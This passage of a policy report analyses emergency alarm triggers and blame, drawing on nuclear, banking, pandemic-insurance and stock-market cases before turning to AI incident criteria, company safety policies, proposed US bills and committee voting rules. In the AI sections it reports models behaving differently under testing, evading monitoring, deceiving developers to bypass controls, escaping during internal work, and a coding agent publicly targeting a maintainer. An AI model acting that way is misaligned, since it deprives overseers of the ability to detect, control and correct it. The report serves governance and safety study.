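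If staff perform badly in a drill and the plant identifies and corrects the weakness, the NRC does not count the weakness itself against the plant, though failing to notice it can count against the plant. The NRC reasons that plants might stop identifying weaknesses if doing so brought a penalty.

### Late declarations

Nuclear plants have declared emergencies late even when they had a detailed list of triggers. The NRC warned them about this in 1985, after two serious delays, and in 1995 it told its inspectors that 15 minutes was a reasonable goal for declaring an emergency. According to the NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011), inspectors found 13 real events between 2000 and 2009 in which a plant declared an emergency too late or not at all. The NRC concluded that a goal was not enough and changed its regulations to require that plants be able to declare an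 emergency within 15 minutes.

Thirteen cases in ten years is not many for a country with 104 commercial reactors, but it is hard to tell how often managers hesitate without knowing how many events called for a declaration. All 13 concerned Unusual Events or Alerts, and none required protective measures for the public. That fits the idea that managers hesitate most when a declaration seems least worthwhile, though it may only mean that minor events are much more common than serious ones.

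Plants had meanwhile been reporting good results from drills. Declaring an emergency is easier in a drill, because the evaluators expect it and the plant doesn't have to tell outsiders that it is really in trouble. Drills had also become predictable. The NRC found that almost every major exercise moved up through the emergency classes in order, released radiation after the General Emergency, and stopped the release before the exercise ended. Staff were practising for a sequence that a real accident would probably not follow. The 2011 rules therefore called for more varied exercises, including some with little or no release.

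### When the trigger itself is wrong

A manager who follows a faulty list can raise a false alarm or miss a real emergency without making a mistake. The NRC blames the company for the list. Under the 2026 scale, a faulty action level can bring a Yellow finding if it would have prevented a plant from declaring a General Emergency, and a White finding if it would have prevented the plant from declaring a Site Area Emergency. It can also bring a White finding if it would have led automatically to needless protective steps for the public. Inspectors can issue these findings without waiting for an emergency.

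The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* describes an error at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. When staff replaced some radiation monitors, they miscalculated the readings that would require an Alert, a Site Area Emergency or a General Emergency. The error could have led the plant to over-classify an event and local authorities to take unnecessary action. In February 2014, the NRC issued a White finding to the operator of the Farley plant in Alabama over the threshold values for the plant's two highest emergency classes.

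These cases show blame moving from the person who applies a trigger to the organisation that wrote it, but it doesn't always stay there. The NRC may decide not to penalise an error that dates back more than about three years and has no reasonable link to current performance. It gives miscalculated thresholds for radiation monitors as a possible example. This encourages companies to look for and report old errors, but it also means that nobody may answer for a mistake that could have misled operators for years.

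Some triggers are badly chosen from the start. When NEI (2024) revised the model list, it removed an action level that depended on samples of radioactive liquid. Collecting the samples in the field and taking them to a laboratory could take several hours, but staff are allowed only 15 minutes for an assessment. NEI admitted that the action level had not been vetted sufficiently for the previous version.

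The same revision dropped several Unusual Events that NEI considered too minor, including a release of radioactivity at more than twice the plant's permitted limit for an hour. NEI argued that staff could handle such a release through ordinary procedures, without activating the emergency plan. This reduces false alarms, but it also shows that the industry has a say in the threshold. NEI represents the companies that bear the disruption when a plant declares an emergency, so there is reason to check its judgment of what is minor. The NRC provides that check, and has since added the new version to the methods it accepts.

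### Banks that looked healthy on paper

Congress gave bank regulators mandatory triggers in 1991. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors had let insolvent institutions stay open, often in the hope that they would recover, and the eventual losses grew. Prompt corrective action, the new system, sorts banks by capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. As a bank's capital falls below successive thresholds, its regulator must impose tighter restrictions. Once capital is almost gone, the regulator generally has 90 days to close the bank or place it under government control.

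The arrangement rightly targeted supervisors' incentive to wait. A supervisor who closes a bank faces furious owners at once, while one who waits may have changed jobs before the losses appear. But Congress tied the triggers to capital, which lags behind other signs of trouble because a bank can make reckless loans for years before it has to record the losses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2011 that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund after the 2008 financial crisis. Most banks that fell below the capital thresholds went on to fail or remained in trouble.

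The bank failures of March 2023 exposed the same weakness. Silicon Valley Bank held long-term bonds that had lost much of their value as interest rates rose, but accounting rules kept most of those losses out of its regulatory capital. It still counted as well capitalised shortly before depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and it failed within two days without tripping any capital trigger.

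Supervisors could act without a trigger because they had broad powers to intervene over poor management or risky practices, and examiners had already found serious weaknesses at the bank. The GAO concluded that regulators had been too slow to escalate from raising concerns to compelling the bank to fix them. In 2024 it also criticised the Federal Reserve's procedures for giving examiners too little clear guidance on when to escalate. Supervisors who used their discretion against an apparently healthy and profitable bank would have had to defend the decision without a numerical threshold to cite.

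### Insurance that did not pay and a market that closed too soon

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which Madhav and colleagues use as a case study, was meant to get money to poor countries early in an outbreak. Part of it was insurance. Investors bought bonds and would lose some of their money if an outbreak met conditions in the contract. For Ebola, the conditions included at least 250 deaths, at least 20 of them in a second country.

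The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,000 people. Only a handful died in neighbouring Uganda, too few to meet the insurance's condition on deaths in a second country, so it paid nothing. That condition measured how far the disease had spread, but the Congo needed help whether or not people were dying across the border. It also conflicted with the purpose of early funding, because successfully containing the outbreak would prevent a payout.

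Investors wanted conditions that were easy to verify and seldom met, because they lost money on every payout. That raised the payout threshold for reasons unrelated to the need for help. When the insurance failed to pay, critics such as Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, blamed the design of the bonds rather than whoever had applied the conditions. The facility's separate cash fund, which had more flexible rules, did send money to the Congo.

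China's stock-market circuit breaker, which took effect at the start of January 2016, had the opposite fault. A 5% fall in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the markets for the day. The index hit both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day of the year, and again on January 7, when the markets closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

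China's trading halts were meant to give investors time to think, but they seem to have made them hurry to sell. With the two thresholds so close together, anyone who saw the index approach 5% had to sell quickly or risk being unable to sell, and their selling pushed the index further down. The regulators themselves said that the harm had outweighed the benefit. No official could be blamed for ordering the closures, so attention turned to the people who had designed the system. Xiao Gang, the head of the securities regulator, lost his post the following month, though he had also been in charge during the 2015 crash.

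Circuit breakers can work with other settings. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%, and close for the day only at 20%. They used the 7% halt four times in March 2020 without abandoning the system. The wider gaps make it less urgent to sell before the next threshold, and if the alarm is false, a brief halt does less damage than closing for the day.

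### Dangers that nobody listed

Fixed triggers may miss a new kind of danger because the people who write them work from the dangers they already know. Adding a condition after a crisis helps only if the next crisis is similar. Capital thresholds, for example, suited banks that had made bad loans, but a run by frightened depositors brought down Silicon Valley Bank before its capital figures showed a problem.

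Defenders can reply that a list does not have to be complete if someone has the authority to go beyond it. The emergency director's clause provides that authority at nuclear plants, and the World Bank's cash fund did something similar when the insurance failed. That authority answers the complaint that officials would be powerless, but the bank supervisors of 2023 are strong evidence that officials may not use it.

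However, a judgment trigger gives the choice back to the official, along with some of the blame. For the official whose threshold rose to 60% because the danger was not on the list, a clause that merely permits escalation removes the charge of breaking the rules. It might restore F to 4 and M to 6, in which case the official's threshold would return to 40%, the same as with no trigger.

A clause that imposes a duty can do better, because failing to escalate becomes a fault in itself. If the institution also treats reasonable but mistaken alarms leniently, F might fall to 2 and M rise to 18, giving a threshold of 10%. That is still well above the 3% for a listed condition. Reviewers can check whether a reading crossed a set limit, but they will find it harder to prove that an official should have recognised something unprecedented.

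The nuclear rules go some way towards this. The published description of each class gives reviewers a common standard, so the director does not have to defend a bare hunch. The NRC also says it encourages conservative decisions, meaning those that lean towards safety, when events are uncertain. But its grades for over-classification make no exception for a declaration based on judgment. If a director declares a Site Area Emergency on ambiguous evidence, local officials close the schools, and the declaration turns out to be wrong, the director has to rely on the inspector's view of the mitigating factors.

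The size of the step matters too. A director who is unsure can declare an Alert, bring in more staff and move up if conditions worsen. Bank supervisors could also have started small, with a formal demand for better risk management, but their procedures were unclear about when to take stronger action. To limit the discretion that supervisors had been slow to use, the GAO has since urged Congress to consider new triggers based on signs of trouble other than capital.

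## Triggers for AI emergencies

Governments and AI companies have not agreed on which signs of an AI emergency to monitor. Bank regulators, by contrast, can check a bank's capital, although it is a late sign of trouble. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It defines loss of control as the failure of human oversight to constrain a general-purpose AI system acting on its own.

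### What a trigger could observe

Test scores can give a warning before a model hurts anyone. Developers set a model tasks related to dangerous work, such as planning a cyberattack, and see how far it gets. The developer usually runs the tests and learns the results first. It can get a reassuring score without lying, for example by giving the model too little time or too few tools. Somani and colleagues warn that models may also behave differently in tests than in real use, which may mislead the developer too. If the score is high, the company can argue that the test was easier than a real attack. OpenAI avoided that argument over Astra by acting on what it could not rule out.

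Incidents are harder to dismiss, but they come later and the evidence is scattered. A developer can see that its model helped someone with a weapon, but not what that person did next. Hospitals and police may see the harm without knowing that a model was involved. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) calls this detection asymmetry and adds that developers, who see most hazards first, have the least incentive to report them. Even when someone connects the harm to the model, the developer can reply that it would have happened anyway.

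A developer's own monitoring is also the most likely source of evidence that it has lost control of a model. After the September escape at OpenAI, outsiders didn't learn of the resulting pause until days later. A capable model might evade the monitoring altogether, so a lack of alerts is weak evidence of safety. People could also disagree about whether an escape was a loss of control or an ordinary software fault, which is one reason for the shared definition that Somani and colleagues recommend.

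The speed of AI research could matter because models that do AI research may help build more capable successors, which speed up the work again. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose AI assistant makes research two to three times faster and whose next model makes it ten times faster. In this scenario, many of the company's researchers feel that explosive growth is starting. Federal officials have heard of the idea but give it low priority, and they have no figures of their own. Any estimate of the speedup depends on a guess about how fast the work would have gone without AI, so a company that wanted to stay below a limit could choose a baseline that makes the speedup look smaller.

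In each case the developer has the best data. Wasil and colleagues would reduce its advantage with regular government interviews of employees and auditors stationed inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper from the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues suggest that outsiders could also watch for unusual behaviour through the interfaces that ordinary users see. They accept that this gives only a partial view. It would not cover models still in training, such as the one involved in OpenAI's September escape.

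### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues drew up a set of triggers and tried them on real cases. Their question was whether an incident needed an international response, so "escalate" in their scheme means that countries must coordinate. "Alert" means that countries should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. An assessor works through eight criteria:

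1. Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did the developer lose control? Any of these means escalating at once, with or without confirmed harm.
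4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic, the top two levels of a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the problem require international coordination?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was this a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

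The criteria led to five escalations, two alerts and three discards.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of the Grok chatbot made sexualised images of people without consent, including minors | Escalate |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-written fake news | Escalate |
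| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
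| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The scheme worked best on sudden, serious incidents in which AI's part was easy to trace, such as the espionage. It also detected harm that built up gradually. At the peak, Grok users were producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Any one image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but the fourth criterion let the assessors judge them together. The paper is not quite consistent about the result. It reports that the images as a group reached the severe level, but also that neither the images nor the psychological harm reached that level in any single category on the numerical scale, so the rating depended partly on the assessors' judgment.

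The decisions to discard the ricin case and the school shooting are harder to accept. The third criterion is meant to let officials act before harm occurs when a model helps with a weapon, but the ricin case failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Having to prove AI's involvement first may delay officials just as long as having to prove harm. The first criterion allows for degrees of confidence, so requiring less confidence in weapons cases might fix this. The school shooting failed the same criterion because AI had not caused it. Yet if the allegation is true, OpenAI's systems flagged a danger and the company did not pass the warning on. Criteria that cover only what an AI system did will miss cases where people fail to escalate.

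The trial also provides little evidence about false alarms. Gomez and colleagues chose ten incidents that had already attracted attention, and they accept that other assessors might have classified some of them differently. Measuring how often the criteria would raise false alarms would require applying them to a large sample of ordinary reports.

### Laws that wait for harm

Through the trial, Gomez and colleagues identified four weaknesses in existing rules. The most serious for early action is that most legal triggers require confirmed harm. Their main US example is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A model theft counts as an incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury, and a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. Harm from a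 catastrophic risk counts once the catastrophe has begun.

The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI's September escape injured nobody, so it would apparently count in California only if it met those conditions.

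The European Union's AI Act also defines a serious incident by its results. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues treat the rights clause as a partial exception because a breach can occur without physical damage.

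In the earlier worked example, society's threshold for a brief restriction was a 2% probability of harm. By the time harm is certain, p is 100%, and M has shrunk because some of the harm is already done. Gomez and colleagues argue for acting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible damage is likely without action, and when no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects. Public health already has triggers of this kind. The International Health Regulations require countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

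These laws also require developers to report incidents, but a report does not oblige anyone to stop a model. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that under the code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should lower F for the employee deciding whether to send one. It does not help the official who receives the report, who now knows about the danger and still has to choose what to do.

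The other three weaknesses concern what the rules measure. Most of them assess incidents one at a time, so they can miss a million small harms with the same cause. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Some thresholds, such as "serious harm" to health, are too vague for a developer to test against its own data. EU rules for banks and other financial firms use more practical measures, such as whether a computer failure affects over 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours.

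Finally, some harms have no starting point. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A trigger that responds whenever such harm exists would stay on permanently, and officials would learn to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. Developers would first have to agree on how to classify the harm, because each company now publishes figures under its own definitions.

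### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Companies have gone further than these laws by promising to act on test results before any harm occurs. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called such promises if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model until they are ready. Zhang and colleagues call the documents that set out these commitments frontier safety policies, and compare them to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

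Anthropic published the first well-known policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. It set stricter safeguards for each higher level of dangerous capability and committed the company to pausing training if the safeguards fell behind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses High and Critical thresholds. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without further protection. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have proposed yellow and red lines. Crossing a yellow line calls for extra protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on development or release.

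Such triggers sometimes prompt action before a danger is confirmed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. The step was also easy by the standards of an emergency, since the safeguards were ready and Anthropic did not have to withhold the model.

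AI developers' promises have been weakest where keeping them would mean stopping. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the decision publicly. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its measures would protect society only if other developers took similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

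The argument against pausing alone may well be right. A company that does so loses a great deal and prevents little harm if a competitor builds the same model a month later. But the argument is strongest when the trigger fires, so a company that accepts it has a reason to revise any threshold it is about to cross.

A mandatory trigger shifts blame less when the people it binds think it might be rewritten. In the earlier example, a mandatory trigger changed an official's F from 4 to 1 and M from 6 to 36, which lowered the threshold from 40% to about 3%. Suppose that a manager at an AI company faces the same figures but thinks there is a 50% chance that the executives will rewrite the rule, in which case the manager would get the blame that applies without a rule. The expected values are then 2.5 for F and 21 for M, so the threshold is about 11%. If the manager puts the chance of a rewrite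 at 90%, F is 3.7, M is 9 and the threshold is 29%.

Executives get even less protection, because an investor who asks why the company stopped can also ask why they didn't change the rule. If they loosen a threshold and a disaster follows, they can say they were responding to new evidence or to a competitor, which is harder to condemn than breaking a written promise. The trigger therefore protects junior staff who obey it but leaves the people who can stop a large training run with much the same incentives as before.

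SB 53 closes part of this gap. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Developers can still change the framework, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. This makes ignoring a threshold riskier than changing it, though an executive who changes one has to give reasons that critics can quote later.

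### Proposals for public triggers

A trigger that restrains a company is harder to rewrite if someone else wrote it. Several proposals would give the decision to a government or a panel, but they differ considerably in how much they specify in advance.

| Proposal | What sets it off | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Conditions fixed in advance | No one, since activation is automatic | Emergency powers, including temporary restrictions |
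| Convention on an intelligence explosion | Signs of explosive progress | Expert panel, guided by benchmarks | One-month pause and negotiations |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Commerce Secretary | Order to halt |
| MONITOR Act | Plan to release an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | A dangerous model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Power to block it |

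Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare powers that take effect automatically when specified conditions occur. Officials could then demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions on AI systems and open international channels. Courts would set limits, and the government would have to be transparent about what it did. Automatic activation would spare officials the blame for declaring an emergency, although they would still have to choose which restrictions to impose. Naming the conditions is the hard part, and Wilkinson and colleagues leave that to each government. They also stress that private companies control most of the relevant information, so an "automatic" trigger might depend on a company's decision to report.

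To deal with the speed of AI research, the convention would have the United States promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when an intelligence explosion began. An intelligence explosion here means a period in which AI advances technology as dramatically as the industrial revolution did, but much faster. A panel of experts would decide whether one had begun, using technical benchmarks and economic indicators as a guide. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to negotiate rules for what came next.

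A panel makes sense because no single benchmark marks the start of such a period, and a formal announcement turns a gradual change into an event that politicians can respond to. The president could also point to the experts if the alarm proved false. The blame would then fall on the panel, whose members might prefer to wait another month for more data, and much would depend on how they voted. They would also know that they could probably make only one announcement, since a second would carry little weight if the first was mistaken. The plan assumes that progress is slow enough for delegates to assemble and that the United States is more than a month ahead. If its lead were shorter, the government could break the promise as easily as a company can rewrite its policy.

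The three bills in the table appeared in Congress, or returned in revised form, in late 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI's escapes in 2026 happened during internal work, so a check at release would have missed them. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent organisations for testing, and FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards.

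The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to address the pace of research directly. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development. Outsiders can check inputs such as computing power more easily than an estimate of how much AI has accelerated research.

The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act is closer to a judgment trigger. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the government could stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger." The Commerce Secretary would have to decide when a danger fits that description. A secretary who used the power would have clearer legal authority than Howard Lutnick had in June, but an angry company would still blame the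 secretary. The requirement that the danger be "immediate" also encourages waiting, because the evidence for a small early step usually concerns a danger that is still some way off.

A precise trigger can set a high bar, as Anthropic's draft bill shows. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

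Those numbers specify how large the harm must be, but not how probable. For harm on that scale, the alarm-threshold formula would justify a brief restriction at a low probability, but an official who has to defend the word "imminent" in court will want a high one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the matter because it lost two models to a government order in June. Its complaint about vague standards may still be right, but its interest is a reason not to let the company choose the threshold.

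The MONITOR Act changes who has to justify themselves. Under a licensing system, a model stays unreleased until the regulator approves it, so an official who is unsure can wait. If an approved model later causes a disaster, the official who signed the approval can be blamed, whereas few people will notice the benefits lost to a delay. The blame for a false alarm (F) therefore falls and the blame for a missed danger (M) rises, possibly so far that the regulator holds back models at probabilities of danger below society's threshold. Critics have long said the same of drug regulators. AI companies would be rich enough to complain loudly about delays, which might offset some of this caution.

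A separate bill from July addresses the ability to carry out an order to halt. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Throttling matters for early action because slowing a service for a few hours disrupts its users much less than shutting it down.

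Under the SAFE AI Act's timetable, the Commerce Secretary could have the power to issue emergency halt orders but little evidence to justify using it. Hashim and colleagues report that this power would arrive almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. If the evaluators and safety standards are among the later measures, until then the Secretary would rely largely on what the companies chose to reveal.

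## Committees that share the decision

An official who must decide alone whether an AI model poses an immediate danger has good reason to want others to share the decision. A collective decision body is a group whose advice, vote or consent the official needs before escalating. The usual argument for such a body is that several experts know more than a single official, but it also spreads the blame.

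### What the group has the power to do

An advisory body gives an opinion that the official may ignore. For example, the Emergency Committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) advises the Director-General, who alone can declare an international health emergency.

Even advice that binds nobody can shift blame. In the worked example from the first section, the official's F is 4 and M is 6, so the alarm threshold is 40%. If the committee recommends escalating, a false alarm becomes easier to excuse and silence harder. F might fall to 2 and M rise to 12, which gives a threshold of 14%. If it recommends waiting, F might rise to 6 and M fall to 3, and the official will hold back until the danger is 67% likely. (These numbers are again invented.)

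A voting body makes the decision itself, under a rule that sets how many votes an escalation needs. One proposed example is an expert panel that would announce an intelligence explosion.

A consent requirement lets each of several people or bodies block the step. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, US regulators could protect its uninsured depositors only if two-thirds of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury Secretary agreed, and the Secretary had to consult the president. They agreed within a weekend, so requiring several approvals doesn't always cause a long delay. But agreement may have been easier because the bank had already failed and everyone involved could see what refusing might lead to.

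When a warning comes earlier and is more doubtful, rules that require everyone's consent favour the most reluctant official. Suppose five officials agree on the probability of danger but would act at different levels: 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If all five must consent, the group acts only when the probability reaches 80%. It acts at 40% if a majority is enough, and at 10% if any one official can act alone.

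A body that only reviews decisions afterwards cannot delay an alarm. For example, Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors grade a plant's emergency declarations, but they influence a shift manager's decision only through the blame the manager expects from them.

### Who signs the alarm

Sharing blame does not by itself make officials raise the alarm earlier. If five officials split the blame for both mistakes equally, each faces 0.8 for a false alarm (F) and 1.2 for a missed emergency (M), and the threshold stays at 40%. Each official has less to lose from either mistake, so they may pay less attention.

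In practice the split is seldom equal, because usually only an alarm carries somebody's name. Howard Lutnick signed the letter that took Anthropic's models offline. If he had not sent it, no document would have identified who failed to act. If one of five members signs the alarm and takes all the blame for it, while all five share the blame for silence, the signer's F is 4 and M is 1.2. The threshold rises to 4/5.2, or 77%, which makes the signer much less likely to escalate than an official who decides alone.

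A committee would do better to reverse this arrangement by issuing alarms in its collective name and making one named person answer for any decision to wait. That person's F would be 0.8 and M would be 6, so the threshold would fall to 12%. This arrangement requires someone to record each decision to wait, which committees rarely do unless they have to.

Governments use shared authority to shift blame. *Blame avoidance in hard times* (Hinterleitner, Honegger and Sager, 2022) examines press conferences that Switzerland's seven-member federal government held between March and December 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government blamed the cantons, the country's regional governments, more often and more openly when it shared responsibility with them than when emergency law concentrated responsibility in its own hands. Under emergency law, it put more blame on citizens and, to a lesser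 degree, experts. The study covers only what ministers said about blame, so it doesn't show whether they acted earlier under either arrangement.

### Experiments on shared responsibility

People who delegate a decision can also shift much of the blame for it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put players in groups of four. Player A could give everyone 5 points, give 9 each to A and B and 1 each to the other two, or let B choose between these splits. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take away up to 7 points from the rest of the group. Most of the punishment for the unfair split went to A when A chose it, but to B when A delegated and B chose it. Avoiding punishment was a strong motive for delegating.

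Voting complicates this because only some members are pivotal, meaning that their vote changes the group's decision. In a panel of three that votes in turn, the last member is pivotal if the first two disagree. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014), players voted one after another on how to divide money between themselves and recipients who had no vote. The recipients could punish each voter separately, and they punished pivotal voters significantly more for an unpopular outcome. Some voters also seem to have voted so that someone later in the order would be pivotal.

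That result may not be robust. A 2023 thesis from Hamburg, *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, failed to replicate the extra punishment and found that recipients responded to how unkind a vote was. Recipients also punished voters less for choosing the default option, but this effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for other motives. In most emergencies the default is to do nothing, so any leniency towards defaults would reduce the blame committee members face for not escalating.

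Being in a group can change what people are willing to do even when nobody can punish them. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered participants money to let a laboratory mouse die. Some participants decided alone about one mouse, while others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, all of which died if even one member took the money. Significantly more people took the money in the groups. They could tell themselves that somebody else would probably take it anyway, and their estimates of how likely their own choice was to decide the outcome explained much of the difference. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment that used charity donations instead of mice.

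El Zein, Bahrami and Hertwig (2019) argue in *Shared responsibility in collective decisions* that people join groups partly to protect themselves from regret, punishment and stress. Their examples include predicting natural disasters. El Zein and Bahrami then tested part of this idea with 125 participants and repeated the test with 496. Participants chose between lotteries, either alone or by voting in a group. The worse their last result, the more likely they were to switch from deciding alone to joining the group.

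These experiments are about selfish choices and gambles, so they are only indirect evidence about alarms. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes a more relevant experiment, in which smoke entered a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups, compared with the 98% expected if each had been as likely to report it as a student alone. Each student saw two others sitting calmly and took that as a sign that the smoke was harmless.

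### How many votes an alarm should need

The number of votes required to escalate has a large effect on both missed dangers and false alarms. In a committee of five who judge independently, for example, each member might have a 60% chance of recognising a real danger and a 10% chance of seeing one when there is none.

If one vote is enough, the committee misses a real danger only when all five miss it, which has a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 1%. It avoids a false alarm only when all five correctly see nothing, and 0.9⁵ is 59%, so it raises a false alarm 41% of the time. For a rule that needs k votes, the probability of an alarm is the sum, for every j from k to 5, of

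C(5, j) × aʲ × (1 − a)⁵⁻ʲ

where a is 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not, and C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of five.

The last column of the table is based on an assumed 5% chance of danger before anyone votes. It uses the losses to society from the earlier example of a brief restriction, 1 for a false alarm and 49 for a missed warning.

| Votes needed | Real dangers caught | False alarms when there is no danger | Expected harm |
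|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 41% | 0.41 |
| Two | 91% | 8% | 0.29 |
| Three | 68% | 0.9% | 0.79 |
| Four | 34% | 0.05% | 1.62 |
| Five | 8% | 0.001% | 2.26 |

Requiring two votes to act is the best rule here. Majority voting, which many committees use by default, causes nearly three times as much expected harm. Requiring unanimity causes about twice as much expected harm as letting one member decide alone, and only slightly less than never acting, which has an expected harm of 2.45.

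The number of votes required to escalate should depend on how probable danger is given those votes. If only one of five members sees danger, its probability falls from 5% to about 1%, which is below society's 2% threshold, so escalating would be reckless. The probability is 14% if two members see danger and 69% if three do. A brief restriction should therefore need two votes, and a drastic measure with a threshold of 30% should need three.

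Members of real committees are seldom so independent. Suppose that half the time all five follow the same briefing, which is right about real danger 60% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. Under the two-vote rule, the committee then catches only 76% of dangers. Requiring just one vote increases this to 79%, but the committee then raises false alarms a quarter of the time. Adding members who read the same briefing would not help much. Giving members separate sources and having them write down their judgments before they talk would help more, because they might otherwise copy each other's calm, as Latané and Darley's students did.

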